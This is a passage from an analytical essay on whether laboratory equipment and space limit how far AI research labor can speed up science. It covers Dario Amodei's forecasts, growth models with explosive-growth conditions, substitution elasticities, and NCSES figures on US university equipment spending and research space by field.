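In chemistry and materials science, the main limit on physical capacity seems to be cost. Companies already sell experiments as a service, and automated laboratories suit some of the work. More spending should bring more capacity, although some raw materials are scarce. Some battery compounds are also explosive or toxic, so letting AI agents test them freely is risky.

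Astronomy and particle physics depend on a few enormous facilities that take years to build, so higher prices bring no new capacity for a long time. Astronomers can partly get around this by reanalyzing past observations. Tomašev and colleagues object that old data cannot show what an intervention would have done, but astronomers cannot intervene on stars anyway, so reanalysis is closer to ordinary research in astronomy than in biology.

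The limit is firmest in medicine, where equipment is only a small part of it. Trials need volunteers, who may become harder to find as AI tailors treatments to smaller groups of patients. Trials of treatments for chronic diseases also need years of follow-up. Crop research faces a similar delay. An agent may design a drought-resistant plant in an afternoon, but Tomašev and colleagues expect a proper test to take one or more growing seasons in several climates.

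## The view that better thinking can stand in for much equipment

Dario Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before becoming chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that much smarter researchers would need far less laboratory work for each discovery. Most arguments for a physical limit treat the amount of laboratory work per discovery as fixed.

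### Returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labor or capital its marginal return. An air force with plenty of pilots and few planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon. The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The copies would have no bodies, but they could operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell human scientists which experiments to run.

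He expects five things to hold such a system back:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
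- People impose limits, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials.
- Physical laws don't bend.

Equipment falls under the first two items, as hardware that takes time to build and as the accelerator that would supply the missing data. Amodei thinks these limits are tight at first, but that intelligence gradually "routes around" most of them. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or it might help build a bigger accelerator. Only the first replaces equipment with thinking. A bigger accelerator is more equipment, so that example supports the view that laboratories can grow along with AI.

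### The tenfold estimate

Amodei thinks biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene editor CRISPR. He argues that they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

He gives three reasons for thinking that skill limits the number of discoveries more than experimental capacity does. The same few people often make them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. The successful projects were also often small, and few people believed in them.

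This evidence is suggestive but weak. A researcher who succeeds once usually gets a better laboratory, which makes a second success likelier. People remember the cheap projects that worked and forget the ones that failed. Biologists in the 1980s had noticed only an odd pattern of repeated DNA. They did not show that it belonged to an immune system until 2007, when they exposed bacteria to viruses, so experiments took up part of those 25 years.

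Amodei uses the tenfold rate to predict that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one. He reasons that experiments and new hardware take a minimum time and need several rounds, but that many projects can run in parallel. Ten parallel projects, however, need ten times as much bench space and material as one, unless each project needs less. His argument about waiting times doesn't explain where the extra capacity would come from.

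Amodei's tenfold forecast could come true even if thinking is a fairly poor replacement for equipment. If physical inputs take 30 percent of spending and the elasticity of substitution is two-thirds, the formula from the section on growth models gives 9.6 times the output for a thousand times the labor, and at most 11 times however much labor is added.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's position has changed little, though he has added some doubts. In early 2026, he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI, which he thought could be only one or two years away. Around the same time, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he was 90 percent confident of reaching such AI within ten years. His remaining doubt about its abilities concerned work that is hard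 to check, such as making a discovery like CRISPR. He is almost certain that AI will get there, but his forecast for biology depends on discoveries of this kind.

In June Amodei discussed the chemist Derek Lowe, a well-known critic of the idea that medical research can speed up the way chip-making did. Lowe argues that engineers designed chips, but nobody designed the body. According to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, Amodei basically agreed and called biology a "super messy evolved system". He still expected AI to make sense of the complexity, but said he couldn't be confident.

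In a November video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*, 2026). This was bolder than his forecast in the 2024 essay, where the timeline began only once powerful AI existed. Agrawal and colleagues had already suggested discounting forecasts from heads of AI companies, because optimistic timelines help them raise money.

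### Five ways to get more from a laboratory

The case for better thinking doesn't depend on Amodei's dates. Thinking can save laboratory work in at least five ways.

The simplest way for better thinking to stand in for equipment is to choose better experiments. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), between 22 and 35 percent of AI-designed proteins attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent. At those rates, a laboratory needs three to five tests per success instead of seven to ten. The possible gain depends on how often tests succeed now. If one test in ten works, perfect choices can raise the yield only tenfold, but if one in 10,000 works, they can raise it up to 10,000-fold. Amodei adds that a well-planned first round of experiments lets the second focus on the questions that matter.

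A new measurement method can save more, because every laboratory can use it from then on. Cheap genome sequencing, for example, lets laboratories answer far more questions on the same budget, and it counts as extra equipment in the growth formula. But inventing such a method also takes laboratory work, and Amodei counts microscope design among the steps that need repeated attempts.

AI can also find things in data that scientists have already collected. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced an enzyme system found in existing DNA records. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026), about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 sequences, and researchers then confirmed the result in the laboratory. Two weeks later, Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking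 controversy* (2026) reported that the announcement was disputed. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and finding out will take more experiments. Anthropic built its own laboratory for this kind of work. Similarly, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, a biology research organization, writes in *Arc Discoveries* that a computer search found the piece of DNA behind a gene-editing method called bridge editing, but that the discovery also needed strong laboratory work.

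A good theory can make some experiments unnecessary. An engineer who knows how steel behaves can calculate whether a beam will hold without testing every design. Biology has few theories that reliable. AlphaFold does a similar job for protein shapes, and Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physics modeling. But it was trained on structures that biologists had measured over those decades.

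Finally, one experiment can answer several questions. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how each of four nutrients affects cell growth, and needs eight cultures with a nutrient and eight without it to see the effect. Testing the nutrients one at a time takes 40 cultures, eight with no nutrients and eight for each nutrient. The laboratory can instead grow 16 cultures, one for every combination of the nutrients. Each nutrient is then in eight of them, so each comparison is as precise as before. With 15 nutrients, 16 well-chosen combinations can replace 128 cultures, but only if the nutrients don't change one another's effects. In living cells they often do, and the laboratory then needs more cultures to separate the effects.

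These savings can multiply. A laboratory that doubles its success rate and answers two questions per microscope session instead of one gets four times as many answers from the same microscope. The savings can also overlap, because once theory has made a test unnecessary, another method can't save that test again.

### Correlation and cause

The most serious objection to reusing old data is that observations alone usually can't show what causes what. Suppose patients with a high level of some protein often have liver scarring. The protein may cause the scarring, the scarring may raise the protein level, or something else may cause both.

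In the last case, inflammation is the hidden cause. Half the patients have it, and of these, 80 percent have high protein and 80 percent have scarring. Among patients without inflammation, both figures are 20 percent. Within each group, protein and scarring are independent of each other. A researcher who looks only at protein and scarring will find scarring in 68 percent of high-protein patients and 32 percent of the others. The protein looks like an excellent drug target, but a drug that removed it would leave the rate of scarring unchanged at 50 percent.

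Data from a million more patients would make the 68 and 32 figures more precise but no less misleading. A researcher who had suspected inflammation and measured it could compare patients with the same inflammation status, and the link would disappear. Giving a randomly chosen group of patients a drug that lowers the protein would directly test whether the protein is the cause.

Inherited gene variants can sometimes be used to test whether a protein causes scarring. Parents pass on gene variants more or less at random, so if people who inherit a variant that lowers the protein have less scarring, the protein is probably a cause. This works only if such a variant exists and affects scarring in no other way.

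Amodei's broader reply is that he is describing a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments. He says the most common misunderstanding of his argument is that it concerns AI that only analyzes data. He also lists the scarcity of data from deliberate interventions among biology's main problems. So the objection weakens the case for reusing old data much more than the case for better experiments. Old data can still shorten the list of proteins worth testing, but the remaining proteins still have to be tested.

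Some fields also have little existing data to reuse. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that cancer has no equivalent of the collection of protein structures that made AlphaFold possible. The missing data on how cancers develop "has to be grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging." The article also argues that AI does best with single molecules, which are the furthest removed from actual diseases. Both points seem right for cancer, but less so for diseases with a single molecular cause, such as sickle cell anemia.

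### Learning which experiments to run

Choosing experiments well takes judgment, and scientists acquire much of theirs by watching experiments fail. If AI has to learn the same way, its judgment will also depend on laboratory capacity. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain essential where data are sparse, and assume that it will be hard for AI to match for about ten years. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the physical world will limit how fast AI learns. Speakers at a biotechnology conference in May 2026 discussed a tenfold acceleration of this kind. SynBioBeta concluded in *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) that the acceleration depends on better training data and on models learning from the results of their own experiments.

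There are two good replies. Amodei said in the interview with Patel that skills learned on tasks with checkable answers already carry over substantially to tasks without them. Also, the learning only has to happen once, because every copy of a model can use what one copy learned, whereas a human scientist's judgment is lost when the scientist retires.

These replies make it likely that AI can learn judgment with far fewer experiments per researcher than people need. They don't show that it has done so, and the agents' weak LabBench scores suggest that it is still far from doing so.

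### Too many good ideas already

Another objection is that laboratories already have more good ideas than they can test, so better thinking would only lengthen the list. Amodei's own evidence partly supports this. He says that important discoveries have often waited years for lack of support from other scientists, and gives the example of mRNA vaccines, where someone already had the idea.

Scientists can have many plausible ideas without knowing which are good. Most new drugs that fail in clinical trials fail because they don't work, so drug companies evidently can't tell in advance which will work. A laboratory gains more from choosing well when it has more ideas to choose from and they differ more in value. The objection that scientists already have plenty of ideas holds only where they also know which are best, as in particle physics, where everyone would like more data from a larger machine.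 Elsewhere, part of the problem may be persuading funders, and AI could help with that only if they trusted its judgment.

### Findings that would decide the matter

Researchers could test this view directly by giving AI agents half of a laboratory's instrument time and its scientists the other half, then counting the confirmed findings from each. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the agents' findings per instrument session keep rising. If they level off while models keep improving, better thinking can no longer reduce the number of experiments needed for each finding.

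Research budgets provide another test of how well thinking can replace equipment. As AI makes research thinking cheaper, equipment's share of research spending should fall if the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, and rise if it is below 1. A rising share would count against the strong claim that thinking can replace equipment without limit. Amodei's forecast could still be right, because the tenfold speedup he predicts is possible at an elasticity of two-thirds. His forecast would be wrong if major new biological tools were still appearing about once a year several years after AI reached the level he describes.

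Economists could also compare laboratories of the same size that adopt the same agents but differ in how well equipped they are. If the elasticity is above 1, the poorly equipped laboratories should gain more in percentage terms, because thinking makes up for the missing equipment, and if it is below 1, the well-equipped ones should.

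## The view that equipment can grow along with AI labor

Microscopes, incubators and laboratory buildings come from ordinary industry, so a shortage of them lasts only until industry makes more. People who hold this view can accept that every AI-generated hypothesis needs a physical test. They argue that research makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more equipment for testing.

### Ideas pay for equipment, and equipment yields ideas

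Growiec (2022) gives a formal version of this argument in *R&D Capital*. He calls research and the accumulation of research capital a "dual engine" of growth. Ideas make workers more productive, the economy turns part of the extra output into research capital, and the new capital helps researchers find more ideas. He proves that this loop can sustain steady growth even with decreasing returns and a constant population.

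Two equations give a simple version of the loop, with the number of people held constant:

```
new ideas per year = c × A^p × K^q
output = A × K^0.4
```

A is the stock of ideas and c is a constant. K is the economy's capital, and laboratories get a fixed share of it. The exponents p and q measure how much past ideas and equipment help research. A fixed share of output becomes new capital each year, so in the long run capital grows as fast as output.

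Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.3 and the stock of ideas doubles. Output doubles at once, and part of the gain goes into new capital. The new capital raises output further, which pays for more capital, until both reach about 3.2 times their old level. The larger stock of ideas raises the flow of new ideas by 41 percent, and the extra capital raises it by another 41 percent, so the flow doubles. Ideas then grow at the same percentage rate as before, with no extra people. Without the equipment term, the flow would rise by only 41 percent each time the stock doubled, and the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

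Steady growth requires the exponents to match exactly. If q is a little smaller, growth slowly fades, and if q is larger, growth accelerates. Estimates differ on how close the real economy comes to a match. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) uses a p of −2.4, based on Bloom and colleagues' evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and a q of 0.1. With p that low, steady growth would require a q of about 2, so the loop on its own is far too weak.

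Growiec and colleagues think the same history shows that researchers have lacked equipment, not that ideas have become harder to find. In their view, only more and better equipment can end this shortage. If q equals 0.42, their estimate of equipment's share of research, steady growth needs p to be 0.3, which means that past ideas would have to help research, though by less than in the example.

The loop also depends on the subject of the research. A better robot or a cheaper solar panel raises production, which pays for laboratories. A drug for a rare disease may matter more to patients, but it does little to increase the supply of laboratory equipment.

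### When machines supply the research labor

AI strengthens the loop because output can now buy research labor as well as equipment. Davidson and colleagues, including Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, define the amount of AI labor as software quality times the number of chips times the quality of each chip. In their model, AI does some share of the tasks in software research, chip research, all other research and ordinary production. Progress in software or chips increases AI labor in all four areas, and higher output buys more chips.

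Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising without limit, when the automated shares satisfy this condition:

```
software research + 5 × chip research + production + 0.5 × other research > 1
```

The weights depend mainly on how much progress research produces in each area. When research input grows by 1 percent a year, chip quality improves by about 5 percent a year, software by roughly 1 percent and the economy's general technology by 0.32 percent. The weight on other research is 0.5 rather than 0.32 because better general technology also leads the economy to build more capital.

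Automating either all software research or a fifth of chip research brings the sum to 1, while automating all of biology, chemistry and the other sciences brings it to only 0.5. Growth could therefore take off without a contribution from experimental biology, and the richer economy could then pay for more equipment for biologists.

But the model's research equations have no term for instruments, although a team designing a better chip needs clean rooms and test production as well as computing power. The weight of 5 comes from Bloom and colleagues, whose method counts equipment as additional researchers, so it reflects what happened when research labor and equipment grew together. AI that supplied only the labor would probably contribute less to chip research than that weight implies, so the model partly assumes what it would need to show, that laboratory equipment can grow along with AI labor.

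The 2026 version, retitled *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), uses a more general network of research sectors. It simulates automating all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity, where output in the equations becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means very fast growth until something outside the model, such as energy, slows it down. In the 2025 condition, the same combination gives a sum of about 1.3, and chip research accounts for most of the excess over 1.

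### How quickly the bottlenecks shrink

The 2025 condition assumes that AI and human tasks combine with an elasticity of 1, so unautomated tasks slow growth but do not cap it. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model uses a much lower elasticity. Davidson and colleagues report in the 2026 version that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. A literature review by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, presents this as the main contrast between the two models.

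Under Amdahl's law, a project's maximum speedup doubles each time the work left to people halves, so the speed of automation matters a great deal.

According to Bayesian Investor, Jones assumes that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate the remaining work halves roughly every 34 years, while at 20 percent a year it would halve about every three. The two sides can therefore accept the same formula and still make very different forecasts. In a laboratory, the remaining work is mostly manual, such as thawing cells, loading samples and repairing instruments.

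### Robots that build robots

Automating this manual work, and the construction of the laboratories themselves, would matter more than automating research. In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then make copies of themselves. Automating research alone might not have this effect. This is consistent with the condition from the 2025 model, which gives production a weight of 1 and research outside software and chips a weight of 0.5.

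Suppose a group of factories and robots can make everything needed for a second group, including the robots that run it, in two years. The number of factories and robots then doubles every two years, which is growth of 41 percent a year, and the laboratories they build can grow at that rate too. If the process still needs people at some stage, each new factory has to share them with the others, and growth slows.

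*Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, from Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, estimates the chance that each of three loops in AI development can sustain accelerating progress by itself. The estimates are about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for making more chips. These are judgments about chips, but the ranking makes sense for equipment in general, because a second factory produces about as much as the first, while discoveries often get harder to make. Factories also take much longer to build than software takes to improve, so the loop most likely to sustain acceleration may be the slowest to start.

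Bayesian Investor, who forecasts general-purpose robots by about 2030, argues that software is no longer the main obstacle, and that the remaining ones are mostly ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training robots for particular tasks. The evidence for such an early date is weak. It relies heavily on the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and those tasks are largely software. Bayesian Investor asserts that the trend in this measure extends to physical work, but a robot has to cope with slippery tubes and worn-out joints as well as planning.

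Jones expects some manual tasks, such as rewiring the electrical system of a renovated building, to resist automation for several decades. Converting a room for an electron microscope involves work of this kind. If he is right, laboratories will grow no faster than electricians and other tradespeople can build them.

### Five years of unequal growth

Suppose AI research labor grows tenfold a year and laboratory capacity grows by 20 percent a year. Twenty percent is already fast compared with the growth of American research capital, which was 3.4 percent a year from 1968 to 2019 by Growiec and colleagues' measure.

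If the elasticity of substitution is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and equipment's share is 0.3, research output each year multiplies by

```
10^0.7 × 1.2^0.3 = 5.01 × 1.056 = 5.29
```

Over five years this comes to 5.29^5, or about 4,160 times the starting output. Without new equipment, output would still reach about 3,160 times its starting level, so the growth of laboratories adds only 31 percent. If the elasticity really were 1, equipment would be little cause for concern.

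With an elasticity below 1, the same growth in labor and equipment gives much less. In the table, s is the elasticity and each figure is a multiple of the starting level.

| Year | AI labor | Laboratory capacity | Output, s = 1 | Output, s = 0.75 | Output, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.4 | 28 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 148 | 31 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.1 | 785 | 52 | 6.9 |
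| 5 | 100,000 | 2.5 | 4,160 | 76 | 8.3 |

At s = 0.5, output grows by about 20 percent a year from the fourth year on, the same rate as the laboratories. By then, another tenfold increase in AI labor makes almost no difference. At s = 0.75, output still grows by 45 percent in the fifth year, but its growth rate is also falling toward 20 percent.

Expanding laboratory capacity raises output by a larger factor when the elasticity, s, is lower. If capacity doubled every year, it would reach 32 times its starting level after five years. Output would then be about 8,900 at s = 1, roughly twice the figure in the table. It would be 760 at s = 0.75, ten times the table's figure, and 107 at s = 0.5, 13 times the table's figure.

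Even then, equipment capacity would grow far less than AI labor, which would grow 100,000-fold. But equipment doesn't have to match AI labor for this view to be useful. Research output that grows at 20 percent a year doubles in less than four years, and building equipment faster would shorten that time.

Some of the money for more equipment is already in research budgets. A laboratory that spends 30 percent of its budget on physical inputs and 70 percent on labor could more than triple its physical inputs if AI made labor nearly free. That gain comes only once, and it is smaller while the laboratory still has to pay technicians. Further growth depends on larger budgets. Rich countries spend roughly 3 percent of their output on research, so they could spend much more if they thought it worthwhile.

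### Electricians, permits and specialized suppliers

One objection is that laboratories can't be built quickly, even with enough money. Construction requires permits and electricians, who typically train for four or five years in the United States. Only a few companies make the most advanced electron microscopes. A new laboratory building often takes about three years to plan and build, and in the example AI labor grows a thousandfold in that time.

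For the first few years the objection is mostly right. Laboratories can get some extra capacity from their existing equipment. The microscope in the first section runs for 5,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so enough staff to run it around the clock could increase its running time by up to 75 percent, less the time lost to maintenance. Laboratories are also a small part of all construction, so higher pay can draw electricians away from offices and shops long before anyone has trained new ones.

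Expanding AI labor also takes construction, since it usually requires more chips, data centers and power. Of the three parts of AI labor in Davidson and colleagues' model, only software spreads by copying. If more spending couldn't speed up construction at all, AI labor would struggle to keep growing tenfold a year, and the gap between AI labor and equipment would be smaller than in the example. If more spending can speed up construction, data centers will compete with laboratories for the same electricians, and AI companies may well pay more.

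Permits are slow because of rules, which governments can change, though this may take years. Companies can also shorten the wait by getting approval before they need it, as the drug-design start-up Capable did with its protocols.

An initial delay matters less than how fast capacity grows afterward. Suppose builders add no laboratory capacity for three years and then double it every year. After five years, capacity is four times its starting level, compared with 2.5 times under steady growth of 20 percent a year. At s = 0.75, output is 118 times its starting level instead of 76 times. But annual doubling would probably require robots that can do most of the construction, so this reply to the objection depends on the forecast for robots.

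Specialized suppliers are the hardest part of the objection to answer. A company that makes electron microscopes can't hire the experts it needs away from office construction, and a new factory pays off only if orders stay high for years. The company may therefore let its waiting list grow until it is sure demand will last. Governments and large laboratories could help by committing to buy instruments several years ahead.

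## How much equipment and space scientists use, by field

The examples in the previous section assumed that physical inputs make up 30 percent of research spending, but American universities report spending only about 3 percent on equipment. The gain from AI labor depends heavily on the share spent on physical inputs, so it matters what the 3 percent includes and how it varies between fields.

### Three cents of every dollar

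The figure comes from a yearly census of universities and colleges by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. These institutions spent $117.7 billion on research in fiscal 2024, which ended in June 2024 at most universities, according to NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). NCSES's *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures* breaks down nearly all of that spending by type of cost.

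| Type of cost | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 51.5 | 44% |
| Indirect costs | 26.2 | 22% |
| Other direct costs | 25.5 | 22% |
| Money passed on to partner organizations | 10.5 | 9% |
| Equipment | 3.6 | 3% |
| Software | 0.2 | 0.2% |

Indirect costs are overhead, such as administration and the upkeep of buildings. Other direct costs include supplies, travel, tuition waivers, consultants and computer fees. NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey* (2025) defines equipment as movable items that cost more than a threshold each university sets, and includes the cost of delivery and setup.

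Universities spent $2.7 billion on equipment in fiscal 2022, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment*, and a third more in fiscal 2024. Research spending as a whole rose by a fifth over the same period, so equipment's share only rose from 2.8 to 3.1 percent. Because the share changes so slowly, it is unlikely to look very different in the fiscal 2025 results, which NCSES released in November 2026.

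### Equipment by field

NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures* lists equipment purchases by field. The shares below are those purchases divided by each field's research spending.

| Field | Research spending ($ billions) | Equipment ($ millions) | Equipment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 7.5 | 556 | 7.5% |
| – Chemistry | 2.5 | 209 | 8.3% |
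| – Physics | 3.1 | 238 | 7.7% |
| Engineering | 19.3 | 1,086 | 5.6% |
| – Metallurgical and materials engineering | 1.1 | 99 | 8.7% |
| Computer science | 4.0 | 162 | 4.1% |
| Agricultural sciences | 4.8 | 196 | 4.1% |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 4.4 | 140 | 3.2% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 20.8 | 653 | 3.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.2 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Health sciences | 38.5 | 519 | 1.3% |
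| Psychology | 1.7 | 16 | 0.9% |
| Social sciences | 3.9 | 28 | 0.7% |

The share of research money spent on equipment ranges from under 1 percent to nearly 9 percent, depending on the field. Health research lowers the average because it receives a third of all the money and spends very little of it on equipment. Without health research, the average would be 3.9 percent.

A low share of research spending on equipment doesn't necessarily mean that a field needs little equipment. Universities spend 1.9 percent of their humanities research money on equipment, a larger share than in the health sciences. Health research also pays for many other things, which lowers equipment's share. The figure for mathematics is less reliable because NCSES had to estimate 49 percent of it. Some universities reported their equipment spending without dividing it by field.

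The averages also cover people who do very different work. Physics includes theorists, who may need little more than a computer, so the share for experimental physicists must be above 7.7 percent.

### Research space

Space is the other physical input that NCSES measures by field. Gibbons (2024), in *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions*, reports that 602 American universities and colleges had 240.2 million square feet of research space in fiscal 2023. The total covers only indoor floor area that universities assign to research, so it excludes corridors and crop fields. NCSES's *Science and engineering research space in academic institutions* gives the figures back to 2007.

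| Field | 2007 (millions of sq ft) | 2023 (millions of sq ft) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research space | 187.9 | 240.2 | 28% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 44.8 | 61.2 | 37% |
| Engineering | 28.4 | 42.0 | 48% |
| Health sciences | 37.0 | 40.0 | 8% |
| Agriculture and natural resources | 27.9 | 36.6 | 31% |
| Physical sciences | 20.3 | 24.7 | 22% |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 8.4 | 9.2 | 10% |
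| Social sciences | 6.0 | 6.7 | 12% |
| Psychology | 4.9 | 6.1 | 24% |
| Computer science | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.6 | 1.9 | 19% |

Space for research animals, which the table counts within the fields that use it, grew by only 11 percent, to 19.8 million square feet.

Universities' total research space grew by about 1.5 percent a year, a rate that would double it in 45 years, whereas the previous section's example had laboratory capacity growing by 20 percent a year. Universities started building 5.5 million square feet in fiscal 2022 and 2023, at a cost of almost $7.3 billion, or about $1,330 a square foot. Adding 20 percent to all research space in one year would take 48 million square feet and about $64 billion, which is more than half of what universities spend on research in a year. They would have to start building at 17 times their recent pace.

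Universities often don't start all the construction they plan. They planned 10.6 million square feet for fiscal 2022 and 2023 and started about half of it. They planned another 12.9 million for fiscal 2024 and 2025. The federal government has paid 3 percent or less of the cost of new research buildings since fiscal 2016, and universities cover most of it with their own funds, gifts and borrowing. Laboratories can therefore grow quickly alongside AI labor only if universities find the money or someone new pays.

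According to NCSES's *Condition of science and engineering research space in academic institutions*, 17 percent of the existing space needs renovation and another 4 percent needs replacing. By Gibbons's figures, universities had put off $14.6 billion of repairs for lack of funds.

### Equipment and space per scientist

The result of dividing these totals by the number of scientists depends heavily on who counts as a scientist. In NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers*, 341,350 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health worked at four-year institutions in 2023. Research was the main activity of 140,000 of them. Using the smaller number, and leaving out equipment for the humanities and other non-science fields:

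```
equipment per scientist = $3.51 billion / 140,000 = about $25,100 a year
space per scientist = 240.2 million sq ft / 140,000 = about 1,700 sq ft
```

NCSES's *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* counts 6,450 mathematicians and statisticians whose main work is research. The same division gives about $3,200 of new equipment a year and 300 square feet per person, an eighth of the average equipment and a sixth of the average space.

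These figures are too high because they leave out graduate students, who do much of the work in a laboratory. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports about 796,300 graduate students in science, engineering and health in 2025, of whom 481,200 were seeking master's degrees. Adding the other 315,000, mostly doctoral students, to the 140,000 scientists lowers the averages to about $7,700 and 530 square feet per person.

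Another weakness of headcounts is that NCSES sorts people by the subject of their doctorate, so a physicist who now runs a biology laboratory counts as a physicist. A rougher method avoids both problems by starting from pay. If a full-time researcher costs an average of $100,000 a year including benefits, across professors, students and technicians, the $51.5 billion that universities spend on pay would fund 515,000 full-time researchers, each with $7,000 of equipment a year and 470 square feet of space. These figures are close to the estimate that includes doctoral students.

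For a single field, the method also assumes that pay takes the same 44 percent of spending as it does overall. In chemistry:

```
research pay = 0.438 × $2.518 billion = $1.103 billion
full-time researchers = $1.103 billion / $100,000 = 11,030
equipment per researcher = $208.8 million / 11,030 = about $18,900 a year
```

| Field | Equipment per full-time researcher, per year | Space per full-time researcher |
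|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | $17,000 | 760 sq ft |
| Engineering | $12,900 | 500 sq ft |
| Computer science | $9,400 | 290 sq ft |
| Agricultural sciences | $9,300 | 1,500 sq ft |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | $7,300 | 480 sq ft |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | $7,200 | 670 sq ft |
| Mathematics and statistics | $4,000 | 370 sq ft |
| Health sciences | $3,100 | 240 sq ft |
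| Psychology | $2,100 | 800 sq ft |
| Social sciences | $1,600 | 390 sq ft |

The figure of 800 square feet per psychologist is surely too high. Psychology professors often do research on time paid for by the teaching budget, so the space data include their offices and laboratories but the research data leave out their pay. Mathematics has the same problem, but its figures can be checked against the headcount method, which gives $3,200 and 300 square feet, not far from the pay method's $4,000 and 370. The large gaps in the table are probably real. A physical scientist uses several times as much equipment as a mathematician, and an agricultural scientist uses far more space than a scientist in any other field. Small gaps, such as the one between biology and the earth sciences, are not meaningful.

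### What the equipment figure leaves out

Institutions count an item as equipment only if its cost reaches a set threshold. In NCSES's *Response summary for Question 13, capitalization thresholds*, 564 of 650 institutions set the threshold at $5,000, and one set it at $300,000. A $4,000 incubator therefore counts as a supply at most institutions. A laboratory may own dozens of such items, and institutions record them all under other direct costs, along with reagents, cell cultures and airfares.

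The figure can also omit large instruments. The research survey excludes construction and renovation, and NCSES's *Survey of Science and Engineering Research Facilities 2023* (2024) includes fixed equipment and any movable item that costs $1 million or more in the cost of a building. If a university buys an electron microscope for a new building, the microscope can count as part of the building.

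Startup packages cause a smaller gap. When a university hires a professor, it usually promises money to equip a laboratory and pay its first staff. In an experimental field, this can be hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. About 6 percent of institutions told NCSES that they could not report this money or similar internal funds, so the missing amount is probably modest. Startup money distorts the spending data for a single laboratory much more, because a professor may buy most of her instruments in the first two years, then report almost no equipment spending for the next eight while using those instruments every day.

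The equipment universities buy in a year is only part of what they have in use. If instruments last ten years, as the microscope in the first section does, and universities bought $2.7 billion of them each year, the equipment now in use cost $27 billion, or about $52,000 per full-time researcher. The laboratory in the first section, with almost €390,000 of equipment per scientist, is therefore very well equipped by American standards.

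Counting the stock of equipment raises capital per scientist but does little to raise equipment's share of spending. That share should reflect the cost of using the stock for a year. Wear costs $2.7 billion a year, and the money tied up in half-worn instruments costs another $0.7 billion at 5 percent interest. The total of $3.4 billion is close to the $3.6 billion that universities reported spending on new equipment.

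Replacing all 240 million square feet of building space at the recent cost of new construction would take about $319 billion, which is about $620,000 per full-time researcher and 12 times the cost of the instruments inside. This overstates the value of old offices, because much of what universities now build is laboratory space, which costs more to build. But the estimate suggests that a laboratory that suddenly needed much more physical capacity would spend more on rooms than on instruments, unless it could use its existing rooms for more hours a day.

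### National facilities and companies

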